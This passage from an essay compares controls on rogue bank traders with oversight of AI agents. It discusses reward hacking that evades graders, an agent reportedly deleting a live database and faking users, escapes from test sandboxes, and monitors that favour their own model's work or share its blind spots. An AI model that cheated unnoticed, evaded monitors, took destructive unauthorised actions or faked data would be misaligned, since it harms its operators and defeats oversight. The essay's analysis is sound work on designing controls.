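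During training, however, the formula applies almost literally. If a model gains a reward of g by cheating unnoticed and loses b when the grader catches it, its average reward for cheating is given by the same expression as the trader's expected result. Training will tend to favour cheating whenever that average is higher than the reward for honest work, even if the model fears nothing. Unlike a court, the developer can make the penalty as large as it likes by changing a number.

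But the penalty applies only to cheating that the grader recognises. If a model can cheat in several ways, training will favour the ones the grader misses, and the developer may end up with a model that cheats less often but more subtly. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the scores from safety monitors out of training altogether. Anthropic uses a monitor in its training environments, but modified it to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Banks have a milder version of this problem, since their traders also learn from seeing who gets caught.

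Checks on an agent in use, then, serve mainly to find and limit harm. Deterrence still works on the people responsible for the agent. JPMorgan Chase wants a named person to be accountable for each system, and that person has a salary and a reputation to lose.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In most of the bank cases, the losses kept growing, so a check that came months late would still have saved a lot of money. But an agent can do all of its damage in one step, for example by deleting data that has no backup or sending a secret to an outsider. A later audit can show what happened but can't prevent the damage.

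The ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a case in which Replit's coding assistant reportedly wiped a start-up's live database when nobody was supposed to change the code. It also generated fake data, including 4,000 fake users. Like Rusnak's fake options, these users could have been exposed by anyone who tried to contact them. The deletion is the harder problem, because only a limit on the agent's access or an approval step could have stopped it.

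Companies are too slow to rely on catching such actions in progress. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 heads of security in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. The security vendor Trellix ran the survey and has an interest in alarming its customers, but even one hour would be too long, because an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour and 5,400 in 15 hours.

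For these actions, the most useful lesson from banking is dual control before the action. Anthropic now has a program that monitors its high-risk tests for attempts to break out of the test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Human approval is slower, and people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. Making the action reversible, for example by holding deleted data for 30 days, is often easier. A leak can't be reversed, so the company has to keep secrets away from the agent or have someone approve every outgoing message.

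The contrast with banks is only partial. Much of the loss at Barings and Société Générale also came within days or weeks, and banks rely on limits that block some orders before they reach the market.

### When the monitor is a copy of the agent

A company may use the same model to do the work and to review it, because it already pays for that model and knows how to use it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how models rate their own actions. They showed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same action in two ways, as something the model had just done in the conversation and as new material in a fresh conversation.

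The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change. In another, they rated working code above failing code about 99 per cent of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89 per cent of the time when they wrote and rated the code in the same reply. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this bias.

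Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so a company can avoid much of the problem by having a separate copy review the work from the beginning. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and weak or absent for examples written by people or other models. A monitor could therefore do well in tests on a standard set of examples but worse on the agent's real work. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

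A fresh conversation may not remove every bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested AI judges in several languages and found that most favoured answers from their own model or a related one more than human judges and unrelated AI judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own. Both papers concern judgements of answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about safety monitoring.

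Copies can also fail together without being biased in their own favour. If the agent misunderstands an instruction, a monitor with the same training may misunderstand it too. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of bad actions and the company adds a second monitor with the same miss rate.

| How the second monitor's misses relate to the first's | Bad actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1% |
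| It misses half of what the first one missed | 5% |
| Identical | 10% |

The NAB traders had to cooperate to cover for each other, whereas two copies of a model can share a blind spot without communicating. A model from another developer should share fewer blind spots, but it costs more, may be less capable, and requires the company to show its code to a second supplier. It is also only a partial remedy, because different developers train their models on much of the same text. The agents that searched for the imaginary contact list came from more than one developer.

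Copying also complicates the closest equivalent to mandatory leave. McCallum suggests clearing an agent's memory from time to time, or replacing the agent with a new one. A replacement without the old agent's notes would have no record of what to hide, just as a colleague who opens an absent trader's post has none. But a replacement running the same model may also treat the shortcut as acceptable and leave it in place, so the stand-in should sometimes be a different model or a person.

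### Advantages that banks never had

Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because AIs can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. That may be true, but the people who oversee AI agents also have tools that no bank could have used on a trader.

The company can record everything an agent does through its systems and search the records again when it learns what to look for. Anthropic did this when it searched old transcripts for break-ins. A bank has emails and recorded calls, but its traders can also talk in person, where the bank has no record of what they say.

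A company can also repeat the same situation thousands of times and change one detail. Nobody could find out whether Leeson would have behaved differently if he had expected an audit. With an agent, a company could run 5,000 tasks in which the instructions mention a random review and 5,000 in which they don't. If the agent cut corners in 1 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The result would still be doubtful if the agent recognised the tasks as a test.

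An agent's access is also easier to limit than a trader's. A trader needs a market, colleagues and a telephone, while many agents need only a few folders and no internet connection, and the company can withdraw access to those folders at once. These limits sometimes fail. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

A developer can also retrain a model, or return to a version from before a bad habit appeared, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training. A bank can give a trader more training, but it can't erase what he has learned. Developers can examine a model's internal calculations too, though so far the results are hard to interpret and can't settle what a model intended.

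Most companies that use agents have only some of these advantages. They can keep logs, run tests and restrict access, but they usually rent the model and can't retrain it or look inside it. JPMorgan Chase asks for rules that would require suppliers to give customers basic controls and enough information to oversee an agent. Without that information, a customer has to trust the developer's account of its own model.

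### Does the comparison assume a motive?

Every trader in these cases knew his entries were false and had a reason to hide something, but an AI agent may have no such reason. Much of agents' recorded misconduct looks more like recklessness or a misunderstood instruction, and people readily see intent where there may be none. The ABA Banking Journal, for example, wrote that Replit's agent created fake data "to cover its tracks", but the fake data alone can't establish that motive. A company that thinks of its agent as a fraudster might spend its budget guarding against an unlikely plot and neglect ordinary mistakes, which are much more common.

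Pistillo and colleagues answer part of this objection. Official American definitions of insider risk cover harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly", so an organisation can treat an agent as an insider without deciding whether it intends harm. They recommend testing models in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously and withdrawing access when something goes wrong, none of which requires knowing a model's motives.

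A stronger reply is that a company has to choose its checks before it gives an agent access, when it can't know how the agent will behave in every situation. Barings did not know what Leeson was doing when it let him run the back office. If a company designs its checks only for honest mistakes and the agent turns out to be deceptive, the checks may fail without anybody noticing. Designing for deception when the agent only makes mistakes is a less serious error, because most of the six rules also catch mistakes. In the billing example, comparing the report with the log would reveal the missing tests whether the agent had miscounted or lied.

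This reply can't justify unlimited spending, since nobody can prove that an agent has no hidden motive. Separate logs and independent tests are worth having for almost any agent, because they also catch errors. Surprise copies, secret samples and a second supplier's monitor cost more and mainly help against an agent that adapts to its checks. A company could reasonably skip them for an agent that only reads one folder and suggests changes, but should be much more reluctant to skip them for one that can move money or alter its own monitoring.
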